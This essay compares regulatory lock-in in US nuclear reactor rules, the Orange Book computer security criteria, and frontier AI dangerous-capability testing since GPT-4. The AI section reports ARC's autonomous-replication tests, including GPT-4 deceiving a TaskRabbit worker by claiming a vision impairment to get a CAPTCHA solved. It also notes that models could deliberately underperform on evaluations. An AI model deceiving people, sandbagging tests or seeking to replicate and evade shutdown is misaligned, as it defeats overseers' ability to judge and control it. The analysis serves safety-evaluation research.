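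One commissioner, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, agreed in *Supplemental View* that small breaks needed more attention, but he objected to some of the wider conclusions people might draw, pointing out that experts had already analysed and predicted this type of accident. His point defends the experts' knowledge but makes the failure to act on it look worse. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and escaped damage, but nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned from the incident.

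### How much of this was lock-in?

The large-break analysis had benefits. Because of it, Three Mile Island had powerful emergency pumps, which would probably have prevented the meltdown if the operators had left them running. The containment also held. According to Walker and Wellock, the reactor contained 66 million curies of iodine-131, and fewer than 20 curies escaped. Although GE had been right about small mishaps, the AEC was right to resist GE's attempt to relax the containment requirements.

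The accident is only moderate evidence of lock-in in the strict sense, because the NRC could have fixed the problem without abandoning the large-break rule. A light that showed the valve's actual position, clearer procedures and better training would have been fairly cheap. The obstacles seem to have been limited staff time and a habit of treating the large break as the hard case. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. The Kemeny Commission also found that the NRC could label a problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and then license an individual plant without resolving it.

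After the accident, the NRC quickly changed its priorities. It tightened operator training and licensing, promoted simulators, sponsored studies of small breaks and set up an office to review problems at operating plants. Walker, in *Three Mile Island* (2004), calls the accident the most important event in half a century of US nuclear regulation. WASH-1400 recovered its reputation, and probabilistic risk assessment gradually became a regular part of the NRC's work. It supplements the analysis of fixed accidents but doesn't replace it, which is reasonable because analysts can overlook a path to disaster.

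The numerical rule has been harder to change, although the NRC added an alternative in 1988. According to the NRC's notice of the change, research had by then confirmed that Appendix K's methods were "highly conservative" and that real cladding temperatures would be much lower than the calculated ones. Since then, a company has been able to use a realistic calculation if it also estimates the uncertainty and shows a high probability of staying within the limits. It may also keep using Appendix K, including the 1971 draft standard for decay heat. The alternative let the industry benefit from better science without making every plant redo its analysis, but it did not change the limits.

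Later experiments found a weakness in those limits themselves. Cladding absorbs hydrogen during normal use and can then become brittle before it reaches 17% oxidation. The NRC published a proposed correction in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), and its staff asked the commissioners to approve a final version in *Draft Final Rule* (McCree, 2016). In July 2026, the eCFR still had the old wording, which covers uranium oxide fuel in two named types of cladding. The NRC's staff had judged that operating plants had enough safety margin in the meantime. The delay is still a clearer example of lock-in than Three Mile Island, because the flaw and a worked-out remedy were both public for years.

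*Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026) explains that the temperature and oxidation limits were originally stand-ins for the real goal of keeping the core in a coolable shape. The limits then influenced which experiments people ran and how they interpreted the results. The industry now wants to leave fuel in reactors for longer, and heavily used fuel can break into fragments and spill out if its cladding bursts. Cladding can burst well below 2,200°F, so a core could meet the temperature limit and still have fuel in places where no cooling was planned.

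### Reactors that don't use water

The rules were a poor fit for reactors that aren't cooled by water. A high-temperature gas-cooled reactor uses helium, which can't boil away, and its fuel has ceramic coatings instead of zirconium tubes. Sodium-cooled and molten-salt reactors run at low pressure, so a broken pipe would not make the coolant flash into steam. A limit on the temperature of zirconium tubes is therefore of little use in judging whether these designs are safe. They also have dangers that rules for water-cooled reactors don't need to cover, such as sodium's tendency to burn in air.

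Developers of these reactors had to work out which requirements applied, then ask for exemptions or propose substitutes. But developers of a new water-cooled plant could draw on the reviews of earlier ones. This gave light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, another advantage that grew with adoption, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

But light water reactors already had a long lead for other reasons. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light water came to dominate largely because the US Navy had adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. Manufacturers then extended the lead. GE sold Oyster Creek at a fixed price on which it expected to lose money, Westinghouse followed, and the two lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts. Utilities ordered four nuclear plants in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Liebowitz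 and Margolis pointed out that the owner of a promising technology can pay early users to adopt it. In this case, GE and Westinghouse did so for the technology that was already ahead.

Cowan describes light water as a technology considered inferior, but this is hard to prove because its rivals never received as much development or operating experience. Regulators also supported other designs. In 1956 the AEC let a group of utilities start building a sodium-cooled fast breeder reactor near Detroit, although its own advisers doubted there was enough information to call the reactor safe. (In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked coolant flow there and some fuel melted, another serious accident with a small cause.) Later the AEC took money from light-water safety research to develop fast breeders. The rules probably reinforced light water's dominance more than they created it.

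In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that would work for any type of reactor. Those rules, 10 CFR Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. In its summary of the rule, the NRC (2026) acknowledges that it wrote the existing requirements mainly for light-water reactors. Part 53 sets safety standards that don't depend on a particular technology and lets developers use risk analysis to justify more of their design and operating choices. According to the NRC's announcement, it also matches security requirements to a plant's risk and lets developers complete licensing in stages. A developer can thus start from the ways its own reactor might fail. The quality of the review will depend more on whether the risk analysis is complete, which is hardest to judge for a design with little operating history.

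Part 53 is voluntary, as the law firm K&L Gates notes in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), and the older rules remain available. The older rules have allowed some novel designs. In 2023 the NRC used them to approve construction of Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten salt. In 2026 the NRC announced its first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. It is too early to tell whether Part 53 makes such approvals quicker or safer.

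More changes are coming, because a May 2025 executive order told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. In July 2026 the agency proposed a further licensing overhaul. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes it as possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. The NRC has also issued a final rule that lets a company applying to build a commercial reactor use the Department of Energy's or the Department of War's authorization of a demonstration version as part of its safety case. This could spare the NRC from repeating sound work. It also means another agency's first review of a new design, done for a demonstration, can become the starting point for commercial plants.

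## The Orange Book: US criteria for evaluating secure computers

In August 1983, the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, the first official scheme for judging whether a computer system is secure. People called it the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. A revised edition became a military standard in December 1985. The Orange Book focused on a single danger, leaks of classified data from a computer that many people shared, much as nuclear regulators had built their rules around one kind of accident.

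### Secrets on a shared machine

Early computers ran one user's program at a time, and the armed forces could protect classified work by locking the machine in a vault. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the military's concern about computer security to this change. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that the military had to treat every program on a shared machine as hostile. Five years later, an expert panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers was costing the Air Force $100 million a year. Every attempt by teams of testers to get past the controls of existing systems had succeeded.

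Ordinary file permissions could not solve the problem. Suppose an officer with top-secret clearance runs a useful program that someone else wrote. The program can read whatever the officer can read, so a hidden instruction could copy a top-secret file to a place where anyone can open it. In the early 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a government-funded research centre, worked out rules to prevent this. Nobody may read anything above their clearance, and a program that can read secret data may not write to a less secret file. Security researchers call these mandatory controls because the computer enforces them whatever the user wants, unlike discretionary controls, which leave people free to share their own files.

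The military at first planned to pay for secure systems of its own. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria and evaluate commercial products against them, as Steven Lipner recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later managed an attempt to build a system for its highest class.

### Seven classes

The Department of Defense (1985) sorted systems into seven classes, and each class from C2 up added to the requirements of the one below. The last column of the table shows Lipner's count of completed evaluations, which includes new versions of the same product and a few network and database products.

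| Class | What it required | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | Nothing; for systems that failed to reach a higher class | Not counted |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, a record of security-related actions, no access to data left over from deleted files | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, and mandatory controls based on them | 28 |
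| B2 | A formal model of the security rules, and a search for hidden ways to pass information | 6 |
| B3 | A tamperproof core that checks every access and is small enough to analyse | 5 |
| A1 | The same features as B3, with mathematical methods to show that the design follows the model | 4 |

A higher rating meant more security features and more assurance, meaning evidence that the features worked. For the B classes, evaluators had to devise at least 15 tests of their own to defeat the protections and spend at least two months testing. For A1, the minimum was 25 tests and three months.

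The mathematical proof for A1 covered the design but not the finished program. Robert Boyer and J Moore, specialists in automated proof, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof", because programmers might not follow the design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI thought proving only the design was a sensible use of effort. He argued that a proof about the code is worthless if the design is wrong, and that companies change their code faster than anyone can prove things about it.

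Later products had to meet some requirements that were not in the Orange Book. An early draft named a real or planned product as an example for each class, but the final version left the examples out. Evaluators who had not written the criteria then had to decide what phrases such as "named objects" meant. IBM's security product RACF, the draft's example for C2, received only a C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not deal with data left over from deleted files. The evaluators' readings became official interpretations that also applied to later products. By the mid-1980s evaluators also wanted detailed design documents for C2 and B1 systems, although the Orange Book required very little documentation at those levels. Companies hired people to write these documents, which their own programmers did not use.

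### Few buyers for the higher classes

The Orange Book expected companies to start at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the military wanted. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or above. SCOMP was the first system to earn an A1 rating, but its original version sold fewer than 30 copies.

Lipner's project at Digital Equipment Corporation began in 1981 and reached full field testing in late 1989. By then the computers it ran on were slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and it could not connect to Ethernet. Lipner cancelled it in 1990 because he thought the market was too small. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which high security made products late and expensive, government agencies bought newer and cheaper ones, and the small sales pushed prices up further. Export controls also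 reduced the market.

Most businesses had no use for secrecy labels because they don't sort their staff by clearance. Banks worried more about someone changing an account balance than about someone reading it. The Orange Book emphasized preventing disclosure over integrity, which means protection against unauthorized changes. It also gave little attention to availability, which means keeping a system running when people need it. NSA's evaluators could not easily write separate criteria for banks. According to *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, a guide from NSA's Trusted Product Evaluation Program, a 1987 law barred the programme from directly addressing the needs of commercial systems.

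The strict rules were awkward for the military too. The Naval Research Laboratory studied a secure message system based on Bell and LaPadula's model and found the system almost unusable. Designers could exempt some trusted programs from the rules, but every exemption weakened the model's security guarantee.

In 1987 a government committee tried to create demand by requiring agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". By Lipner's count, companies completed 30 evaluations up to the end of 1992 and 46 in the next six years, with a peak of 17 in 1994. The policy seems to have succeeded in getting products evaluated. But C2 has no mandatory controls, so the government was promoting systems that lacked the main protection against the leaks that had prompted the Orange Book.

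### Windows NT and the missing network

Marvin Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's architects, acknowledges in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were meant for standalone computers. Bell and LaPadula's rules were hard to apply to a network, where it is not always clear what counts as a user or as data. In July 1987 NSA's National Computer Security Center published the Trusted Network Interpretation, or Red Book, which restated the criteria for networks. Evaluators could rate a whole network as one system, or rate a single component, assuming the other components did their part. The National Computer Security Center (1990) used the second method to evaluate a secure local network product at B2. NSA later conceded in its guide that the Red Book did not cover many of the specific mechanisms in routers and firewalls.

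The centre gave Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 a C2 rating on 31 July 1995. The rating covered the workstation and server versions, but only without a network. Lee and Schell (1996), in *Network Security*, quoted the official product list, which classed both as "standalone workstations". They were writing for Novell, a competitor of Microsoft, though Schell had also helped create the Orange Book. They pointed out that the rating no longer applied once a customer installed a network card, a severe restriction on a server.

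The rating also applied only to computers with their floppy drives disabled, like the two Compaqs the evaluators had used, according to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995). Anyone who could start the computer from a floppy disk could read and delete its files without running Windows NT, as a consultant had demonstrated at a conference that spring. Microsoft also left some components out of the evaluation. It said in *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* that it did this to save time and that the components would have passed.

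The Defense Information Systems Agency nevertheless planned to install Windows NT on every computer connected to a sensitive 6,500-node network. A contractor had told the agency in June that the floppy-disk problem prevented NT from providing C2 security. The agency's chief information officer said she did not know of this conclusion and added, "We look to NSA for authority on these matters". Yet the Orange Book stated that a product's rating did not approve it for any particular setting, and that someone still had to assess each installation. The evaluators had been open about what they tested, but a buyer could easily forget the conditions attached to the rating.

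The rating also came after many buyers had made their choice. Lent's *C2 Certification* (1995) cites a survey that found Windows NT at 23% of federal sites. Its successor, Windows NT 4.0, went on sale in 1996 but did not get a C2 rating until 2 December 1999, eleven weeks before Windows 2000 replaced it. *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (Microsoft, 1999) records that this time the evaluation included networks. It covered four Compaq models running one service pack with one extra patch, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2*.

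### Keeping a rating through new versions

In the mid-1990s, NSA expected a C2 or B1 evaluation to take about a year, not counting the company's preparation. The higher classes took longer. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military data network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of detailed evaluation. A rating applied only to the exact version that NSA had examined, so products could be out of date by the time they appeared on the official list. Hammer (1989), in *Rating Maintenance Phase Program Document*, noted that companies often released a new version every few months.

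In response, NSA created the Rating Maintenance Phase, which let a new version of a product keep its predecessor's rating without a fresh evaluation. During the original evaluation, the company agreed on a plan with NSA and sent at least one employee to an NSA course. This employee, the vendor security analyst, reviewed every change to the product. For each new release, the company wrote a report on the changes, and the analyst defended it before an NSA review board. NSA could also audit the records.

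The procedure at first covered only C1, C2 and B1, where it became compulsory for new evaluations. By 1995 it covered levels up to A1. In the second edition of the same document, Bergendahl, Bottomly and colleagues (1995) called constant re-evaluation "both impractical and impossible". AI developers who reuse a previous model's tests face similar pressure.

It was stricter than the 510(k) route for medical devices in that a competitor could not rely on someone else's rating. Even a company that bought a rated product had to put it through a new evaluation first. The company had to correct the product if anyone found a mistake in the original evaluation, and had to satisfy any new interpretations of the criteria. These are good safeguards against copying an error forward, but Bergendahl and colleagues acknowledged that NSA had no objective measure of how much change was too much. The analyst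 also worked from the same criteria as the original evaluators, so blind spots could persist from version to version, as they can under FDA's change control plans.

### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

The NSA's programme was open only to US companies, so other countries set up their own. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands, among others, wrote counterparts to the Orange Book, and many countries outside the US came to use the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). These European criteria gave more weight to integrity and availability than the Orange Book did, and rated features and assurance separately. Under the Orange Book, a simple device with few features could not get a high rating, however thoroughly its maker had shown that it worked.

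Separate ratings were harder to compare. Supporters of the Orange Book's single scale argued that an ordinary programme manager could use it without understanding the technical details. One of the people behind the scale complained that buyers would now pick and choose requirements and "get hurt real bad".

Companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through two evaluations, so governments combined their schemes in the Common Criteria, whose first version appeared in January 1996. It mostly followed the European approach, but its protection profiles, which are sets of requirements for a particular kind of product, kept something of the Orange Book's ready-made classes. The idea behind the Rating Maintenance Phase also survived. Britain's *Certificate Maintenance Scheme Description* (1996) gave a similar role to a "Developer Security Analyst", and the Common Criteria organisation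 (2004) published rules that let a changed product keep its certificate after a maintenance process.

The requirement for extensive design documentation also outlived the Orange Book, continuing in early Common Criteria evaluations. In the late 1990s a new industry of researchers began finding flaws in commercial software, and Lipner reports that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. Some of the national schemes began to question the process around 2005, and the members eventually concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit. In 2014 the US scheme announced that evaluating a whole operating system was not worth the cost and that it would test only specific, tightly defined features.

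That delay of about 15 years is the best evidence of lock-in in this history, but it is not conclusive because it is unclear whether anyone had a better test ready sooner. The narrower tests are easier to repeat, but they cannot reveal a flaw outside the listed features.

### Good teaching, wrong target

The Orange Book's admirers tend to value it as a guide to building secure systems. Schaefer says it distills what many researchers considered the soundest proven principles. In *LSPP requirements* (2006), a mailing-list message, the software developer Casey Schaufler defended the Rating Maintenance Phase document as the best tutorial on software process "on the planet". He said he had rescued a major operating system just by threatening to impose the document's procedures. Most major computer companies had their operating systems evaluated at C2, and the features C2 required are now common,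 though Lipner thinks companies might have added them anyway.

He is critical of the Orange Book overall, arguing that it led researchers and companies into dead ends, including mandatory controls that few customers wanted and documentation that few people needed. By 2014 a descendant of SCOMP was the only one of the high-security products still on sale.

Whether the Orange Book set its criteria too early depends on what evidence one thinks it needed. In the early 1980s, experts largely agreed on the problem, the mathematical model and how to build a solution, so the timing looked reasonable by Clark's rule about when to write a standard. But they had little evidence that people could work comfortably with such systems or that anyone would buy them, and shared mainframes were about to give way to networks of small computers. The parts of the Orange Book that lasted best came from C2, which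 was meant as a starting point for companies that were not yet ready to build more secure systems.

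## GPT-4 in 2023: the first tests for dangerous capabilities and who adopted them

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no law required it to test the model for dangerous abilities, and no accepted test existed. GPT-4 is a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. As part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI published a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

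OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 of them looked for ways to get harmful results from the model, in areas ranging from privacy to nuclear weapons. OpenAI chose the areas based partly on risks already seen in language models and partly on how users seemed to want to use them. It acknowledged that its way of recruiting experts probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

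On questions about weapons, GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research compared with a search engine, though its answers were often vague or wrong. It could explain security flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them.

### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, the more unusual question of whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously. That means getting money and computing power, setting up copies of itself and avoiding being shut down, all without a person directing it. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, founded the ARC evaluation team that later became a separate organization, METR. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, her team chose this danger partly because nobody could simply turn such a system off and partly because testing for it took less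 specialized expertise than testing for biological weapons.

A language model only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it act. The program carried out the commands GPT-4 wrote and returned the results, over and over. GPT-4 could also reason in writing before it acted and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this system, running on a rented server with a little money and paid access to a language model, could earn more money, copy itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included:

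- tricking a particular person with a phishing attack
- setting up an open-source language model on a new server
- making a sensible plan, including spotting the main weaknesses in its own situation
- hiding its traces on the server it was using
- hiring people for simple jobs through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs

In one trial, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer.

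This exchange attracted more attention than the testers expected, but it was only one step in a much longer task. ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested "ineffective" at replicating autonomously.

OpenAI acknowledged that this finding came from preliminary experiments and that ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on this kind of task. ARC also never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a reliable judgement, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

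Later in 2023, ARC's team found that the released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an early one (*ARC Evals new report*). The team still thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get either version close to replicating itself without fine-tuning. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) described this work in full in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They named the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" and added that a system with it would also have to cope with unfamiliar problems.

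### Why failing a test is weak evidence of safety

Later developers took three things from these tests: a short list of severe dangers, the practice of testing for them before release, and an argument for treating the results as evidence of safety. OpenAI stated the argument plainly two years later. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that until then its models' "own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to release, at least in the areas it was tracking. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

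1. A model needs a certain ability to cause a certain severe harm.
2. Testers tried to get the model to show this ability, and it failed.
3. Therefore, the model lacks the ability.
4. Therefore, it cannot cause the harm, whatever its users want and however it behaves.

The last step makes the argument attractive, because a developer who knows that a model can't build a weapon doesn't have to show that its safeguards will stop every criminal or that the model will always behave well. The argument is weakest where it moves from the second step to the third.

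A success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong method. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from cybersecurity in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of flaws called buffer overflows. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

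Repeating a test does not solve this problem. OpenAI continued to test for replication, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) records no successes in 100 trials. If these had been 100 independent attempts at one task, they would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 3%. But at a rate of 3%, someone who could make 100 attempts would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. More trials would lower the 3% limit, but it would still apply only to a model with the same prompts, tools and training.

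Testers can also forget to use known methods. In October 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. ARC had let GPT-4 reason step by step more than a year earlier.

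A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability when the model fails by a wide margin. METR tries to give models every advantage, including extra training and helpful tools. Barnes told TIME that if a model still gets nowhere near replicating itself, METR is fairly confident that it couldn't do so after release, even if it were slightly more capable. GPT-4 seems to have been nowhere near replicating itself, so ARC's conclusion was probably right despite the limits of its tests.

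How much an undiscovered ability matters also depends on who might use it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that, to rule out misuse, testers only have to draw out the model's abilities better than likely attackers could, which is hard but possible in principle. But a model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester had managed to draw out, or deliberately do badly on the test. The argument is therefore weakest for autonomous action, the kind of danger ARC examined.

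Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that companies could use such early results to justify continuing dangerous work. Barnes agreed that it would be best to stop building larger models until people understood the risks better. But she thought a flawed testing plan was better than none if a company had published it and could improve it. Her colleague Chris Painter admitted that "the evals are not ready".

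### How the approach spread

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) set out a general programme for such tests. Its 21 authors, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC, listed nine dangerous capabilities, among them cyberattacks, weapons acquisition, persuasion and "self-proliferation", which closely resembles what ARC had tested. They suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if it was capable enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it pursued harmful goals of its own. They also wanted separate tests of whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, but the companies' first policies concentrated on what models could do.

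Anthropic (2023) published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking the results of dangerous-capability tests to safeguards or limits on release. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It promised to pause training if a model reached a level for which the safeguards were not ready.

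Anthropic also set a threshold for ARC's tests, which had been exploratory. It gave five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm that would spread an AI agent to poorly protected computers. Each attempt could use about $1,000 of computing. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and reached the warning threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic also called for fine-tuning the model, which ARC had been unable to do with GPT-4.

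Counting a task as passed after one success in ten attempts makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any of the five tasks. With ten attempts per task, it has about a 65% chance of passing each one, and so about a 77% chance of passing at least three and setting off the warning. With only one attempt per task, the chance of a warning would be below 1%.

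OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every area with safeguards in place. A model that could survive and replicate with little human help would be rated critical for autonomy. Examples of medium autonomy included starting a rented server and completing a job on the freelance website Fiverr, which both resemble ARC's tasks. The framework also provided an alternative to the argument from inability, because a model with a dangerous ability could still qualify for release if its safeguards were good enough.

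Google DeepMind then published its Frontier Safety Framework. Its thresholds, called "critical capability levels", are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Barnett and Thiergart note that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks relied on a safety buffer. The developers would look for early signs of an ability and stop or add safeguards before the model became dangerous.

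Governments encouraged the practice too. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments, including testing for self-replication, from 15 companies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish policies for evaluating and reducing severe risks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and seven included plans to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

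The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the methods that had become common among the industry group's members. Developers may test whether a model has a skill that would remove an obstacle to an attack, such as helping a beginner with laboratory work. They may also simulate much of an attack and compare how well people do with and without the model. The option that takes the fewest resources is to compare a new model with one the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, for example, the developer may infer that it is safe too.

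That comparison works much like the FDA's use of predicates for medical devices and has a similar weakness. If testers missed an ability in the earlier model, they may clear the later one because of the same mistake. The forum also warns that two models with similar general scores may differ in a narrow area that matters for an attack.

| Document | Main dangers | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) | Twelve areas, including weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and risky emergent behaviour such as self-replication | Experts probing the model; practical tasks for a model with tools |
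| Shevlane and colleagues (May 2023) | Nine abilities, including weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, AI development and self-proliferation | Tests by developers, outside researchers and auditors, before and after release |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication | Expert-level tasks with a pass mark; tests during training |
| OpenAI, beta version (December 2023) | Weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy | Tests of specially tuned models; ratings before and after safeguards |
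| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Severe risks, with details left to each company | Published plans for evaluation and safeguards |
| Frontier Model Forum (April 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous AI research | Comparison with earlier models; tests of key skills; simulated attacks |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Thresholds based on likely paths to severe harm |

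The release rules cover much less than OpenAI's experts had examined. The GPT-4 system card also covered privacy, bias, economic effects and people relying too heavily on the model. These problems mostly don't count towards the thresholds for catastrophic risk, though companies may handle them through other policies. Shevlane and colleagues left out harms that depend mainly on wider social and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. They also left out failures by models doing important jobs, which they thought existing tests could handle.

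### Copying, shared staff or independent agreement?

Similar frameworks do not prove that one company copied another. Two people asked separately to list the worst things an AI model could help someone do might both include biological weapons. Acknowledgements are better evidence, as are unusual details that two companies would be unlikely to come up with independently.

There is good evidence that developers copied the general form of the frameworks. In its first policy, Anthropic thanked ARC's evaluation team for "substantial advice", and in the announcement it said that ARC's own framework had "inspired our approach". OpenAI praised other organizations for publishing such policies and linked to a post by ARC's team. Later, in footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI credited Anthropic for a similar style of report and Meta for some of the criteria OpenAI used to choose which risks to track.

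Anthropic wanted others to copy its policy. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) listed as one of its successes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. The timing is consistent with Anthropic having influenced them, but Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, and ARC's team had influenced Anthropic first.

The influence of shared staff is hard to separate from copying, because people took the ideas with them. Barnes had worked at OpenAI before her team tested its model. Paul Christiano of ARC advised Anthropic on its autonomy tests and co-wrote the Shevlane and Kinniment papers. Researchers from three rival companies also co-wrote the Shevlane paper, months before any of those companies published a framework. Shared funders could have had a similar influence, but Anthropic's acknowledgements don't help to test this because they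 name advisers rather than donors.

The clearest sign of a common source is self-replication, which appears in Anthropic's and OpenAI's first frameworks and in the White House commitments. ARC had picked it partly because its staff could test it without specialist knowledge of biology, a reason that would not apply to every other group. But the common source may be older than the GPT-4 tests. The system card cites earlier research on why AI systems might seek power, and the people who wrote the frameworks could have read the same work.

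There is a stronger case that companies agreed independently on weapons and cyberattacks. In METR's comparison, eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks or malicious software. Meta's leaders had told TIME that the kinds of risks METR tests for were far-fetched. Meta's later framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but METR does not list self-replication among the threats it covers.

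The British government's AI Security Institute also had its own reasons for choosing what to test. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it says it looks for the greatest potential harm, areas where government has special expertise, and work others aren't already doing. It tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse and for autonomy, but also for effects on society, such as manipulation of people's beliefs. The institute isn't a fully independent check, though, because the British government had worked with METR on its testing.

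Copying and shared staff probably explain why the frameworks all link tests to thresholds and safeguards. Weapons and cyberattacks would probably have been on most lists anyway. A company that started later could have thought carefully about the risks and still borrowed the published format to save time.

### The current frameworks

OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, version 2, dates from April 2025 and tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the one in METR's December 2025 comparison, covers five areas, including harmful manipulation and misalignment.

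Anthropic has changed its approach more. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes thresholds for help with known and new chemical or biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets. Anthropic used to fix a safety level for each future ability. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and it publishes regular reports on the risks of its own models. It had already stopped relying on quick biology tests to show low risk, because its models were passing most of them. For misaligned systems, however, Anthropic still expects that an early safety case may depend heavily on what a model cannot do.

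Autonomous replication, the danger that ARC tested, has become less prominent. METR lists it as a separate threat in only one of the twelve policies, that of the coding company Magic. OpenAI moved it in 2025 to a list of subjects for further research because it thought its account of how replication would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough.

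## What the 2023 tests missed and how developers have changed them

GPT-4 was weak enough that its testers had little reason to fear that it would notice the test and behave differently, or that the test would do any damage. Later models have been far more capable, and some of the habits developers formed in 2023 have worked poorly for testing them.

### Scores that depend on the setup

Better scaffolding made GPT-4 Turbo far more capable of exploiting software flaws. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether scaffolding also changes how safely models behave. Gringras put questions to six leading models, directly and through three kinds of scaffold, and scored about 60,000 answers. The questions tested for bias, untruthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

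Two of the scaffolds hardly changed the pooled results. The third, map-reduce, splits a task into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points. Map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split a question, so most of the copies were answering a different kind of question from the one in the benchmark.

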